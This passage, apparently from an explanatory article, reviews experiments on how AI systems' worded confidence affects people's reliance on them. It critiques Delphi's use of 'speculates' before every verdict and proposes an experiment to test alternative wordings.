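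The researchers measured how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, because the wording carried little of the information in the probabilities.

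In a second experiment, the models' explanations varied in length and were worded to convey low, medium or high confidence. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help people recognise wrong answers.

To simulate a system that hedges when its confidence is low, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. Nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so people's reactions to one remain untested.

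Matching the wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They knew when to doubt the model but usually had no better answer. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people could search the internet, which may be why expressions of doubt improved their answers. In the first-person group, they did their own search for 34.1% of answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of plain ones.

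### From "says" to "speculates"

No published experiment appears to have compared Delphi's two verbs. The closest is one by Zhang and colleagues, described in Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper. In it, an AI system named ShapeBot introduced its reasoning with phrases such as "I think", "ShapeBot thinks" or "ShapeBot knows". Both the strength of the verb and the choice between "I" and the system's name affected how much people relied on it. This supports the idea that changing one verb can matter, and the trivia results suggest that a clear expression of doubt can matter a lot.

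Other results suggest that the change had little effect. The verdict after the verb was still definite, as in "Delphi speculates: it's wrong", whereas in the medical experiment an expression of doubt replaced the opening "yes" or "no". The footbridge experiments also suggest that people keep following moral advice from a source they see as having little authority, particularly when the choice is hard.

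The larger problem is that "speculates" introduced every verdict, whether Delphi was judging genocide or an unanswered phone call, so it didn't help visitors tell good verdicts from bad ones. At Delphi's public accuracy of a little over 80%, the rough limits from the medical experiment suggest that hedging every verdict would make visitors reject more good verdicts than bad ones. The team could have hedged only the verdicts on which its annotators were likely to disagree, which would have shown visitors which ones were open to dispute.

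Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance based on the 2024 experiment, recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

A direct test of Delphi's wording would show people everyday situations, ask for their own judgment and then give them a verdict. The researchers would randomly vary the verdict and its introduction:

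- "Delphi says" before every verdict
- "Delphi speculates" before every verdict
- "Delphi speculates" only where annotators are likely to disagree
- a statement of whose opinion it is, such as "most American annotators would probably call this rude".

Participants would then judge the situation again. As in the footbridge experiments, some would receive one verdict and others the opposite, so that researchers could measure how much the introduction changed the verdict's influence. If the gap between people given opposite verdicts was about 58 points when the introduction used "says", researchers would need roughly 560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point reduction in that gap. Comparing only the first two introductions would require four groups, one for each combination of introduction and verdict, or about 2,200 people if each judged one situation.

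The experiment should also ask participants what share of Americans would agree with each verdict, and compare their estimates with a survey. Researchers could then check the estimates for accuracy even when the moral question has no right answer. The comparison would also test the team's claim that Delphi describes opinion, because a good introduction should bring people's estimates closer to the survey, whether or not their own views change.
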